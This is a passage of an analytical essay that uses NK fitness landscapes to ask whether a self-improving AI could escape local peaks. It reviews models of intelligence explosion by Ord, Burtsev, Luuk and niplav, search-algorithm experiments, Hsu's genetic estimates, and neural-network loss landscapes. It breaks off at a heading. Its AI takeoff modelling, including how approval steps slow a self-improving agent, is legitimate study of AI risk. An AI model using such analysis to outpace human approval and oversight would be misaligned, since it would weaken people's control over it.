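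Ranking machines is harder. Roman Yampolskiy points out that an update to a general-purpose program may improve it in one area and make it worse in another, so it can be unclear whether the update is an improvement. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), he suggests IQ tests adapted for machines as an approximate measure. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, adds that even an agreed ranking would not show how far apart two systems are. For example, chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

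An adaptive walk depends only on how designs rank, but K can also depend on the numerical scale used to score them. Suppose each of several improvements multiplies a program's score by its own factor. The points gained from one improvement then depend on the others, so the parts interact. On a logarithmic scale, the same gains add up, as they do at K = 0. A change of scale can therefore remove magnitude epistasis, but it cannot remove sign epistasis or local peaks, because it never changes which design is better.

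### K depends on how a design is described

K also depends on how someone divides a design into parts and which changes count as a single step. Suppose a device's plug and socket can each follow an old standard or a new one, and fitness depends mostly on whether they match.

| Plug | Socket | Fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.6 |
| Old | New | 0.2 |
| New | Old | 0.4 |
| New | New | 0.8 |

A designer who changes one part at a time cannot get from the old pair to the new pair, because both devices in between are worse. The landscape has two peaks, and K is 1.

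We can describe the same four devices by two different choices: whether the plug is new, and whether the socket matches it. Fitness is then 0.6, plus 0.2 if the plug is new, minus 0.4 if the parts don't match. These choices don't interact, so K is 0 and there is only one peak. A designer who starts from the old pair and changes only the first choice replaces both parts in one step, because the socket must still match the plug. The devices and their fitness values are the same, but different devices are now one step apart.

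If no two strings have the same fitness, a suitable description can leave only one peak in any landscape. One way is to list all 2^N strings from worst to best, number them from 0, and write each number in binary. Changing any 0 to a 1 then always leads to a better string, so there is only one peak, even if the original landscape was uncorrelated. But making the list requires ranking every string, which is the problem the search was meant to solve.

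The claim that intelligence has a low K is incomplete unless it specifies the parts and the steps. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman argue in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that no object has a unique division into parts. A car divides into an engine, wheels and so on if its purpose is transport, but differently if someone wants to fry eggs on the hot engine. Researchers can still measure K for one chosen description, but the result may not hold for another.

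Progress in AI through many small improvements would not by itself show that interactions are weak. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given performance to about a third each year, and attributes this mostly to many small changes that stack up rather than a few breakthroughs. But an adaptive walk at any K produces a record of stacked gains, because it keeps only the changes that helped when it made them. In Kauffman and Weinberger's simulations with 96 loci, walks found about 20 improvements in a row even at K = 16.

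### Can anyone tell whether a small step helps?

An adaptive walk in the NK model uses each neighbour's exact fitness, but a developer has to estimate fitness from tests, and smaller gains need larger tests. Suppose fitness is the share of test tasks that a system completes. On a K = 0 landscape with 1,000 loci, a typical improvement adds 1/3,000, or about 0.03 percentage points. If the old and new versions each complete about half of their tasks and are tested on separate tasks, each needs about 4.5 million tasks before the random error in the comparison is as small as the gain. Testing both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce this number, but it still grows with the number of loci.

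Some abilities also lack a clear test. Ord notes that much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that progress may level off where no such check exists. Yampolskiy describes a program that searches all possible code for a version it can prove is better. This method would need no tests, but it is far too slow to use.

Roli and colleagues doubt that small steps give useful feedback on every problem. They imagine a robot that needs to open coconuts and has only an engine block. The robot may have to combine several discoveries, such as that the block is hard and has sharp corners, before any nut opens. Until then it has no sign that it is getting closer, so there is "no landscape to search". In NK terms, the robot is on level ground, where a walk that accepts only improvements stops. But a robot that already knows how things break could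 recognise a hard, sharp corner as progress. The example therefore shows that some problems give no feedback to a searcher without prior knowledge, but not that most improvements to a mind are like this.

### A searcher that improves itself

The NK model keeps the method of search fixed while the string changes. Yampolskiy reserves the term recursive self-improvement for a system that "gets better at getting better", and says such a system would in theory escape diminishing returns. Ordinary self-improving software still has diminishing returns. For example, if a program that speeds up other programs is applied to its own code, the first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain.

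The effect of improving a searcher depends on which of its abilities improves. Suppose a searcher tries single changes at random on a K = 0 landscape with 100 loci, half of them in the wrong state. At constant speed, it needs about 450 tries to reach the peak. If every improvement also makes later tries 10% faster, the whole climb takes only as long as 32 tries did at the original speed. The last improvement still takes about 100 tries, but together they take less time than one try did at the start. The searcher still ends at the same peak, with an average fitness of 0.67.

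Faster search therefore reaches the same height sooner. A searcher that learned to change several loci at once, or to redescribe the problem as in the plug and socket example, could also escape local peaks, and researchers have simulated some searchers of this kind. But such a searcher could not go higher than the global peak unless it found new loci or new states for existing ones.

### How high is the peak for human intelligence?

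Hsu applies additivity most literally, using it to argue that the peak for human intelligence is very high, although low K alone does not make a peak high. He writes a person's ability as the sum of separate genetic effects, interactions between genes, and an environmental term. If the interaction terms were zero, this would be a K = 0 landscape.

Evidence suggests that interactions between genes account for little of the difference in intelligence between people. Relatives' test scores are similar roughly in proportion to the share of genes they have in common, as an additive model predicts. Breeders also successfully predict the milk yield of dairy cattle with models that ignore interactions.

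Hsu then estimates how many genetic variants affect cognitive ability. In samples of several thousand people, a difference of one standard deviation in ability corresponded to about 40 variants. If the less common version of each gene usually lowers ability and has a frequency of 10% to 20%, this implies roughly 10,000 variants. The estimate is weak because the statistical noise was somewhat larger than the signal. He treats it mainly as evidence that the number is not much above 10,000.

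With N variants of equal effect, one standard deviation corresponds to about √N of them, or 100 if N is 10,000. A person with every favourable version would therefore be about 100 standard deviations above average. Hsu estimates that the mathematician John von Neumann was perhaps 6 above. Nobody has inherited all the favourable versions, but selection could in principle combine them, as it can on a K = 0 landscape. The peak of such a landscape with 10,000 loci is about 82 standard deviations above the mean.

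The figure of 100 does not reflect how rare the unfavourable versions are. In another example, Hsu gives them a frequency of 10%, so the average person carries 1,000 of the 10,000. One standard deviation is then about 32 variants, and losing all 1,000 raises ability by about 32 standard deviations. That is still far beyond any human who has lived, but about a third of the original figure.

The larger problem is that effects that are additive within a population may not stay additive far outside it. Hsu himself explains that if two unfavourable gene variants each have a frequency of 10%, only about 1% of people carry both, so even a strong interaction between them contributes little to the differences between people. He adds that recombination breaks up favourable combinations, so selection works mainly through effects that do not depend on them. He concludes that people differ mostly in "linear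 combinations of nonlinear gadgets", meaning they have the same complicated mechanisms in slightly different amounts.

A simple example shows how badly extrapolation could fail. Let z be a person's additive genetic score in standard deviations, and suppose that true ability is

ability = z − 0.02z².

Since z is a sum over all the variants, the squared term makes every pair of variants interact slightly. This term accounts for less than 0.1% of the population's variation in ability, so researchers would find almost perfect additivity. But ability peaks at 12.5 standard deviations above average, when z is 25, and is back to average when z is 50. The example shows only that data from ordinary people could not rule out this pattern in human ability.

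Selective breeding gives Hsu better support than the population data because it has moved organisms far from their starting point. In the Illinois maize experiment, the high-oil and low-oil lines came to differ by about 32 of the original standard deviations. However, the breeders measured every generation before choosing the next, so they did not have to assume that the effects would stay additive. They were also selecting for a single trait, oil content, which it may be possible to change despite more disruption to the rest of the organism than a change in how well a brain works would allow.

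Even if the effects stayed perfectly additive, improvement would not be open-ended. The number of existing variants is fixed, and once a population had all the favourable ones, any further gain would depend on new mutations.

### Can an algorithm find new uses for things?

Kauffman has extended his argument about new possibilities from biology to economics. Felin, Kauffman and colleagues (2014), in *Economic Opportunity and Evolution*, object that research on business opportunities relies too much on NK landscapes and neglects the new possibilities that keep emerging in economies. Roli and colleagues apply a similar argument to AI, using Kauffman's idea of the adjacent possible. Their case has four steps:

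1. General intelligence requires finding new affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object or deduce one from another. An engine block can be a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a tool for cracking coconuts.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from categories that its design or training has fixed, so it can only recombine what those categories already contain.
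4. An organism can go beyond such categories because it has goals of its own, which come from its need to keep itself alive.

They conclude that no algorithm can have true general intelligence or produce open-ended evolution. As evidence, they cite simulated evolution in programs such as Tierra and Avida, where digital organisms become more complicated for a time and then stop. They accept that algorithms may become powerful and quite general. They therefore leave open that an AI could improve a great deal with the parts it has, but deny that useful new parts would keep arriving.

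The third step is the most doubtful. Roli and colleagues concede that a program could work out how to crack a coconut with an engine block if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that hitting breakable things against such corners breaks them, and that coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is specific to engine blocks, so a program with enough general knowledge could find many uses that nobody had listed for it.

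In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) tested something close to this with 20 tasks that asked for a substitute tool, such as a saucepan for hammering a nail. The language model GPT-4o chose correctly 85% of the time when told to assess each object in turn, almost the same as the 100 human participants. The older GPT-3.5 did far worse. They made the correct object unrelated to the usual tool, so a model could not succeed by picking a word that often appears near "hammer". But the models chose from four objects, and adding five more made both people and models less accurate. Choosing from a list is also easier than noticing an opportunity that nobody has pointed out.

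Mathematics gives stronger evidence. Roli and colleagues describe mathematical discovery as a series of non-algorithmic insights, citing Andrew Wiles's account of his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. AI systems have since proved that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force, one of several such results that Genewein and colleagues list. Both proofs were already implicit in the axioms, so mathematical discovery does not show that people can do something algorithms cannot.

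Roli and colleagues also say that an algorithm's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so none of its actions come from its own internal history. A commenter in the online discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world* objects that a language model has such a history in its trained weights and the text it is working with. This answers the claim about history but not the one about self-preservation, since a model's weights do nothing to keep it in existence. But it is unclear why a system must keep itself alive to find a new use for an engine block. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that experiments might not be able to distinguish a sophisticated algorithm from a true agent. If so, the distinction would not limit the algorithm's abilities.

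Jaeger has since repeated the argument in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues argue that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a simulated society of language-model agents, notes that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose in advance what to measure, although novelty may appear elsewhere. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) defines a system as open-ended relative to an observer if its outputs keep surprising the observer but become more predictable as the observer studies more of them. By this definition an algorithm can be open-ended, and a self-improving agent could be its own observer. The definition makes the question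 testable, but it is less demanding than Roli and colleagues' definition, so a system that meets it would not refute them.

### Do the gains stay large enough?

Improvement could become very slow even with a steady supply of new parts. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asks how much more a mind improves when it uses its improved abilities to redesign itself. He compares this with a nuclear chain reaction, which grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies out if it leads to fewer.

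The argument that self-improvement would die out is that most search problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain in performance, much as the waits for improvements lengthen on an uncorrelated landscape. Yudkowsky argues the opposite from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he concludes that large gains in ability did not require exponentially more selection. He calls this comparison greatly oversimplified. The philosopher David Chalmers had earlier named the key assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

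Recent models turn the difficulty of further progress into a number. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work. The parameter β measures "fishing out", the tendency for good ideas to become harder to find. If A is the computational efficiency of AI, and AI does the research on a fixed stock of computers, then L grows in proportion to A. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β). Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, and slower if λ is smaller.

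In the equation, faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity at a definite date. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous. In reality, if each round of building a better system takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so A stays finite. Growth may also reach a ceiling set by the available training data, the type of hardware or algorithm, or the limits of intelligence itself.

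*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) assumes that capability has a limit, X, and that progress gets harder as capability approaches it. The paper defines capability, x, as the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The model's reproduction number is the rate at which capability gains raise research productivity divided by the rate at which rising difficulty lowers it. Gains amplify one another when this number is above 1 and fade when it is below 1.

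In one of Burtsev's scenarios, the reproduction number starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 when capability is 20% of the way to the limit, and falls below 1 again at about 30%. This brief period above 1 cuts the time capability takes to get halfway to the limit from 24 years to 13. A new kind of architecture could raise X and start another such period. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how fast the difficulty of AI research rises.

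The two models have the same threshold in the simplest case. If x is the logarithm of A, Ord's equation makes dx/dt proportional to e^(λx) × e^(−βx). The feedback then has strength λ and the difficulty rises at rate β, so Burtsev's reproduction number is λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when growth is faster than exponential. The models differ later because β stays constant in Ord's model, while difficulty in Burtsev's increases without limit near X.

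### What a landscape model could add

Both models assume a value for the difficulty, but a landscape model could derive it from how the parts interact. In McNerney and colleagues' model, for example, cost falls as t^(−1/(γd)) after t attempts, where each attempt redraws d components and γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. If A is 1/cost, then dA/dt is proportional to A^(1−γd). This is Jones's equation with β equal to γd, so each extra interaction strengthens the fishing-out effect.

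If γ is 1, β is at least 1 and λ is at most 1, so self-improvement can produce at most exponential growth, and only if the components don't interact and researchers never duplicate work. If d is 3 and AI does all the research, efficiency grows only as the square root of time. Growth is faster than exponential only if γd is less than λ, so weak interactions are not enough if the individual components are hard to improve.

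This version of the model may be too pessimistic about AI. If β were 3, tripling efficiency every year would require the total number of attempts to grow 27-fold a year. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, according to Genewein and colleagues. Computing is an imperfect measure of attempts, but the gap suggests either that β is well below 3 for AI software or that researchers search much better than at random.

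A landscape model can also represent sudden stops in progress. Ord's results on explosive growth require the rate of progress to stay above zero at every level of A. At a local peak, a searcher limited to small steps has a rate of zero, and stronger feedback cannot restart progress because there are no gains to feed back. Researchers could estimate how common such stops are, and how large a change is needed to get past them, by measuring how often one change to an AI system reverses the effect of another.

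## Does a more capable searcher escape the local peaks?

An adaptive walk stops at a local peak because it considers only single changes and accepts only improvements. A more capable searcher need not follow either rule. Computer scientists often test search methods on NK landscapes because they can set the ruggedness. In some recent tests, a program has developed its own search method.

### A neural network that chooses each step

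Amri Sakhri, Goëffon and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering new robust local search algorithms with neuro-evolution*, trained small neural networks to choose which locus to flip next. A network scores each of the N possible flips separately. In the simplest version, its only input is the change in fitness that the flip would cause. The search makes the highest-scoring flip, even if this lowers fitness, and then repeats. It keeps no memory of earlier steps.

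This version of the network has only 81 adjustable numbers, which an evolutionary algorithm tuned over 100 generations. In each generation, the algorithm tried 17 sets of numbers on ten new landscapes and favoured those whose searches passed through the fittest strings. It did not reward individual improvements, so a search could step downhill without penalty if it later reached a better string.

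The table compares the average fitness of the trained networks and two hill climbers on 100 new landscapes with 64 loci. One climber always takes the best improvement, the other takes the first it finds, and both make one random flip whenever they reach a peak. Every search had 2N steps.

| K | Best improvement | First improvement | Best network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.694 | 0.701 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.713 | 0.717 |
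| 4 | 0.718 | 0.726 | 0.744 |
| 8 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.739 |

The networks were clearly better only at K = 4 and K = 8. There they climbed by taking small improvements or, in a version given only the flips' ranking, the median improvement. This resembles the reluctant walks that Nowak and Krug found could end at higher fitness than greedy ones. When no flip improved fitness, the networks took the worst flip available.

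The worst flip works because the network tends to take small or median improvements, and reversing that flip would now be the largest improvement available. The network therefore moves off in another direction, whereas a climber that always takes the largest improvement would go straight back to the peak.

At K = 1 and K = 2, the networks almost always took the best improvement and then stayed at the first peak they reached. In one example with K = 2, the search stopped improving after about 25 of its 128 steps. Amri Sakhri and colleagues also tried the method learned at high K on these smoother landscapes. It worked poorly because the basins of attraction are too large to leave with a single flip, although the search also loses less by staying at a peak when K is low.

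The comparison gives each method the same number of steps, but not the same number of tests. A network needs the effects of all 64 flips before each step, while the first-improvement climber often needs only a few tests. Some of the networks' advantage over that climber may come from this extra information.

What a network learned could also depend on the units of fitness. The researchers tested networks trained on NK landscapes with K = 8 on a different problem, in which variables interact in pairs and scores are much larger. On one set of these problems, the better hill climber scored 397 on average, a network given only ranks scored 418, and one given the sizes of the changes scored 6.

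### A program that chooses how many loci to flip

A search can also leave a peak by changing several loci at once, if it has a way to choose how many. In *Code World Models for Parameter Control in Evolutionary Algorithms*, Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas (2026) had the language model Claude Sonnet 4 write a short program to make this choice. The program predicts the result of each possible number of flips, and the search uses the number with the best prediction. It then flips that many randomly selected loci and keeps the new string if it is no worse.

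The language model worked from a table summarizing 300 simpler searches on one landscape with 50 loci and K = 2. For each range of fitness, the table listed the chance that flipping a given number of loci would help and the average gain. Among low-fitness strings, flipping 25 loci at once helped 87% of the time. Among much fitter strings, one flip helped 0.2% of the time and two flips 3.3%, presumably because many of the searches were already at local peaks. In a simplified listing of the program, the search also flips only 5, 10 or 25 loci at once after 100 tries without an improvement.

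Chacón Sartori and Rodríguez Corominas tested the program on 15 landscapes, with 100 searches of 10,000 tries on each. It had the highest average on all 15.

| Method, K = 2 | Average final fitness |
|---|---|
| Always flip one locus | 0.704 |
| Flip fewer loci after failures (one-fifth rule) | 0.707 |
| Always flip five loci | 0.726 |
| Program written by the language model | 0.739 |

Flipping five loci every time therefore accounts for almost two thirds of the improvement over single flips, and the program adds the rest. The program also did best at K = 3 and K = 4 without being rewritten. When the language model received a general description of the problem instead of the table, its program did worse than the simple methods.

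At K = 2, the program also scored higher than the best network from Amri Sakhri and colleagues, which reached 0.717 on landscapes with 64 loci. The two searches used similar numbers of tests, about 10,000 and 8,000 respectively. The landscapes were different, but this suggests that at low K, changing several loci together helps more than choosing single flips more cleverly.

Another of their tests, a standard problem called Jump, shows the limits of this approach. Fitness rises with the number of 1s in the string but drops just before the string of all 1s, which is the global peak. With 50 loci and a gap of two, the search gets stuck when 48 loci are 1s and can escape only by flipping the two remaining 0s together. A program written for this problem learned to flip two loci there and succeeded in all 100 runs, after an average of 1,342 tries. Methods that respond to failure by flipping fewer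 loci never succeeded.

With a gap of three, the same program succeeded in 78% of runs within 50,000 tries, and with a gap of four it never did. The program is given the number of loci to flip but must find the right ones by trial, and there are 1,225 possible pairs, 19,600 triples and about 230,000 groups of four.

### Knowing which loci interact

A searcher that knows which loci interact can ignore most of these combinations. At a local peak, flipping two loci that do not interact adds their separate losses together, so that pair is not worth testing. The computer scientist Darrell Whitley explains this in a lecture, *Next Generation Genetic Algorithms* (Whitley, 2021). On a landscape with 12,000 loci, adjacent partners and K = 2, only 24,000 of the roughly 72 million pairs of loci interact.

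The same reasoning applies to larger groups. Whitley reports that a search for improving changes to up to six interacting loci found the global peak every time on such a landscape. Adjacent partners are the easy case, however, because a program that works along the string can find the global peak directly, in time proportional to N.

A searcher that knows the interactions can also combine two peaks. A method called partition crossover starts from two parent strings and keeps the values on which they agree. The loci where they differ often fall into groups that do not affect one another. For each group, the method compares the two parents' versions and keeps the fitter one. With 20 groups, it makes 20 comparisons and finds the best of 2^20, or about a million, possible offspring.

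The landscape of 50 separate pairs, where K = 1, shows how much this can help. A random adaptive walk has an even chance of getting each of the 17 or so two-peaked pairs right, so it reaches the global peak about once in 131,000 attempts. If a searcher instead makes ten climbs from random starts and combines the results, a pair stays wrong only if all ten climbs got it wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The chance that all 17 pairs are right is then about 98%.

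Unlike the recombination in Nowak's simulated populations, partition crossover never separates interacting loci on which the parents differ. This implies a theorem, given by Whitley, that if both parents are local peaks, a single flip can improve the offspring only at a locus where the parents agree.

In *Dynastic Potential Crossover Operator*, Chicano, Ochoa and colleagues (2024) developed a stronger version that can also mix the two parents' states within a group. They tested it on landscapes with 10,000 loci and random partners. For 60 seconds, each search repeatedly climbed to a peak, disturbed the string, climbed again and combined the two peaks. The table compares their method with blind recombination, which takes each locus from either parent at random. Fitness is a percentage of the best that any method found on the same landscape.

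| | K = 2 | K = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups when parents differ at 3,200 loci | about 660 | about 8 |
| Time for one structure-aware recombination | 0.02 seconds | 1 second |
| Final fitness, structure-aware recombination | 99.97% | 99.72% |
| Final fitness, blind recombination | 97.90% | 99.35% |

The first two rows come from a separate test with random parents. As K rises, more of the loci where the parents differ interact with each other, until most of them form one large group that the method can't split. Recombination then takes longer and covers a smaller share of the possible offspring. Its advantage in final fitness falls from about 2 percentage points to 0.4.

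Knowing all the interactions does not guarantee success even at K = 2. In principle, combining any string with its exact opposite would give the global peak, because together the two parents contain both states of every locus. Chicano and colleagues tried this on the same 20 landscapes, and every run exceeded the five-gigabyte memory limit. This fits the earlier result that finding the global peak is NP-complete for K = 2 and above.

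### Learning the interactions during the climb

Chicano and colleagues gave their method the list of interactions, but a searcher can also discover them. *Iterated Local Search with Linkage Learning* (Tinós, Przewozniczek and colleagues, 2024) describes a local search that learns them as it climbs. It tests a flip of one locus, accepts an improvement at another, and then tests the first flip again. If the first flip's effect on fitness has changed, the two loci interact, and the size of the change measures how strongly.

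In the three-locus example near the start, flipping locus 2 changes the effect of flipping locus 1 by 0.367, so the method would detect that the two interact. The climb would have tested many of these flips anyway, and reordering the tests lets the method find interactions without a separate round of experiments.

If fitness values are exact, the searcher never reports a false interaction, though it can miss one that has no effect on the strings it visits. If each measurement contained random error, the effect of every flip would seem to change, and the searcher would have to repeat tests to find out which changes were real.

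The method of Tinós and colleagues also uses what it has learned about interactions between loci when it leaves a peak. It picks one locus at random and flips it together with the loci that interact with it most strongly. Interacting loci share some fitness tables, so flipping them together disturbs fewer contributions than flipping the same number of unrelated loci. The search can therefore move some distance from the peak while keeping much of the fitness it has gained.

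### A searcher that picks better tests

A searcher could also be more capable in a narrower sense, by choosing better among the single changes available to any adaptive walk. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, models this with an agent whose skill, b, lies between 0 and 1. With probability b, the agent tests the most useful option available. Otherwise it picks an option at random, which is useful with probability r, the share of useful options. The chance that it picks a useful option is therefore

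p = b + (1 − b)r.

Suppose one option in ten is useful. An agent with a skill of 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests, and one with a skill of 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the first is about 4.8 times as fast. If half the options are useful, the first is only about 1.7 times as fast, because even random choices often succeed. As useful options become very rare, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

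Luuk tested this with simulations on NK landscapes of 100 loci. An agent can test some loci only after it has confirmed others, as in a tree of technologies. Most scenarios also include duds, options that never affect fitness. A test takes one unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten loci need approval, so they take 20 times as long to test in the digital case and 5 times as long in the physical case. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and measured how long agents took to find their last improvement.

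| Scenario | K | Duds per locus | Time, skill 0.1 | Time, skill 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most loci already known | 2 | 0 | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most loci already known, with duds | 2 | 3 | 98 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 4 | 9 | 90 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with approvals | 4 | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 6 | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with approvals | 6 | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

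All the speed-ups stay below 9. In the scenarios with nine duds per locus, about 5% of random tests succeed, and at that rate the formula gives a ratio of 6.2. The measured ratios without approvals are higher because useful options become scarcer as the agents use them up. Approvals reduce the speed-up because both agents have to wait for them, no matter how well each agent chooses.

These simulations show little about the effect of K because Luuk raised K together with other settings. No two scenarios differ in K alone, and none has K = 0.

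They are also weak evidence about escaping from peaks. All the agents ended at about the same fitness, after 9 to 12 improvements on average, so skill affected only how fast they got there. An agent never retries a flip that fails, even though later changes might have made it useful, and any loci that depend on it stay closed. The agent may therefore stop at a string that is not a local peak. Kauffman and Weinberger's walks with 96 loci had about 28 to 47 improvements for K between 2 and 8, which suggests that Luuk's prerequisites, rather than the peaks, ended many of the runs.

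### Why fixed skill is not growing intelligence

An agent in Luuk's model has the same skill at the end of a run as at the start. Luuk argues that the prerequisites still capture self-improvement on a small scale, because confirming one locus can open up many others. But having more options doesn't make the agent better at choosing among them, let it change more loci at once, or speed up its tests. Luuk accepts that better instruments could speed up later experiments, an effect the model leaves out.

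Letting skill grow would not remove the ceiling, because skill is a probability and cannot exceed 1. An agent with a skill of 0.9 could become at most about 1.1 times as fast. The ceiling also depends on the agent chosen for comparison, and it is 1,000 against an agent with a skill of 0.0009. It limits how much an agent can gain by choosing better from a fixed list of single changes, but it does not apply to a searcher that adds better options to the list, such as a combination of two peaks.

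Even a perfectly skilled agent in this model takes only the best single improvement each time, so it would stop at a local peak if nothing else stopped it first. This kind of climbing is guaranteed to find the global peak only at K = 0, although according to Luuk's appendix it "reliably finds the global optimum" at low K. On the landscape of 50 pairs, where K = 1, a greedy walk misses the global peak more than 99 times in 100, but it usually reaches a fitness close to that peak's. The appendix's mistake does not affect the formula for p, which does not involve K.

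### A searcher that sees further as it improves

In *An Exploratory Toy AI Takeoff Model* (2020), the blogger niplav models a search that depends on the searcher's intelligence. The model represents possible algorithms as points on a grid with one to eight dimensions and assigns each an intelligence value. In each round, the AI moves to the best adjacent point if that is an improvement. It then examines every point in a box around itself and moves to the best one. The box grows with the AI's intelligence, so a more intelligent AI can see higher peaks further away.

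On a two-dimensional grid, the number of points in the box grows roughly with the square of the AI's intelligence. An AI with an intelligence of 10 examines about 400 points, and one with 100 examines about 40,000. The AI's computing resources also grow by 0.1% a round, which slowly enlarges the box even when the AI is stuck. If the box eventually reaches a higher peak, the AI jumps to it, and its greater intelligence immediately enlarges the box again.

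niplav ran the model 14 times, once for each size and shape of grid. In nine runs, intelligence made at least one sudden jump after the first round. One jump made the AI about 16 times as intelligent. In another run, the value of the AI's position rose from 11 to 79, then 173, then 246, all within the first few rounds. It then stayed at 246, and only the extra resources kept raising the AI's intelligence.

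niplav capped the grid's values at 256, so this AI had almost reached the maximum. The terrain also comes from an algorithm for drawing realistic mountains, not from the NK model. The algorithm gives neighbouring points similar values and produces few abrupt peaks.

niplav pointed out several of the model's weaknesses in the original post. Real algorithms don't lie on a grid, most of them are probably useless rather than average, and 14 runs are too few for firm conclusions. In a later comment, niplav no longer endorsed the post very much and had hoped to rewrite it. The author's own website rates confidence in it as "highly unlikely".

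The choice of terrain also strongly affects how easily an AI can widen its search. On a two-dimensional grid, doubling the distance searched means examining four times as many points. With 100 loci, searching two changes away instead of one means examining about 50 times as many strings, so under niplav's rule an AI would have to become about seven times as intelligent. On an uncorrelated landscape, the wider search would raise the typical peak by only about 0.03. If intelligence were proportional to fitness, this gain would fall far short of the sevenfold increase required, and no runaway improvement would follow.

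The wider search requires far fewer tests at low K if the AI knows which loci interact. With 100 loci, adjacent partners and K = 2, only 200 pairs interact. The AI would then have to test 300 changes instead of 100, so under the same rule it would need to become only about 1.7 times as intelligent.

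## How strongly do improvements to AI systems interact?

A neural network's behaviour depends on numbers called weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training adjusts all the weights together by small amounts. Developers also choose the network's architecture, its data, its training method and the software around it. These design choices form a separate search space, where each step replaces one option with another. Testing a step often requires training a new network.

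### Why training rarely gets stuck

Training reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors, so a low loss corresponds to high fitness and a local minimum to a local peak. The usual method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. This calculation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network. For a network with a billion weights, an adaptive walk that tested each weight separately would need a billion tests to compare the neighbours.

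Gradient descent stalls where the slope is zero in every direction. Such a point is a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction. If the loss curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others, the point is a saddle, like a mountain pass, and there is still a way down. If each direction were equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the rest, only about one flat point in 10^30 would be a minimum with 100 weights, and practically none would be with billions.

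The directions in a real network are not independent, and fewer of them lead down when the loss is low. Models of random surfaces from statistical physics therefore predict that most local minima have nearly the lowest possible loss. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that saddle points hinder training more than local minima do. The nearly level ground around a saddle can slow training so much that it seems to have reached a minimum. They designed a method that escapes saddles quickly, and it outperformed the usual methods in their tests.

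Minima can be a tiny share of all flat points and still be very numerous, as in Fisher's argument about peaks. But many of a network's minima are equally good, because swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 10^158 ways.

### Why good solutions are often connected

A toy network shows how spare weights can connect separate solutions. It multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and it should return the input unchanged. Its loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1.

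When a and b are both 0, the loss is 1. Changing either weight alone leaves ab at 0, so a search that changed one weight at a time would find no improvement. Raising both weights or lowering both reduces the loss, so the point is a saddle. It lies between two groups of solutions, one with both weights positive and one with both negative. Any route between the groups must pass through a point where a or b is 0 and the loss is 1.

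A second unit with weights c and d removes this barrier. The network now multiplies its input by ab + cd. Suppose a and b start at 1, and c and d at 0. The network can move to the other solution in four stages without any loss:

1. Raise c to 1, which has no effect because d is 0.
2. Lower b to 0 while raising d to 1, so that the second unit takes over.
3. Change a from 1 to −1, which has no effect because b is 0.
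4. Lower b to −1 while lowering d to 0, so that the first unit takes over again.

Large networks usually have many spare weights, and therefore many such detours. In 2018 two research groups independently found curved paths between separately trained image classifiers along which the loss stays low and almost constant. These paths resemble the neutral networks along which a population can drift without losing fitness.

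Later experiments on language models also suggest that poor minima are uncommon. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights. As computing increased, the loss fell along a smooth curve that fitted the results almost perfectly. Frequent stops at poor minima would probably have scattered the results more, but the curve used only the best results at each level of computing, so it could hide some failures.

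The training method still mattered. Simple gradient descent needed 1.67 times as much computation as AdamW, a refinement that adjusts the step size for each weight. Gundlach and colleagues also found it nearly impossible to scale up networks trained by simple gradient descent with more than 128 examples per step. Training can therefore fail even if poor local minima are rare.

### Why easy training does not mean low K

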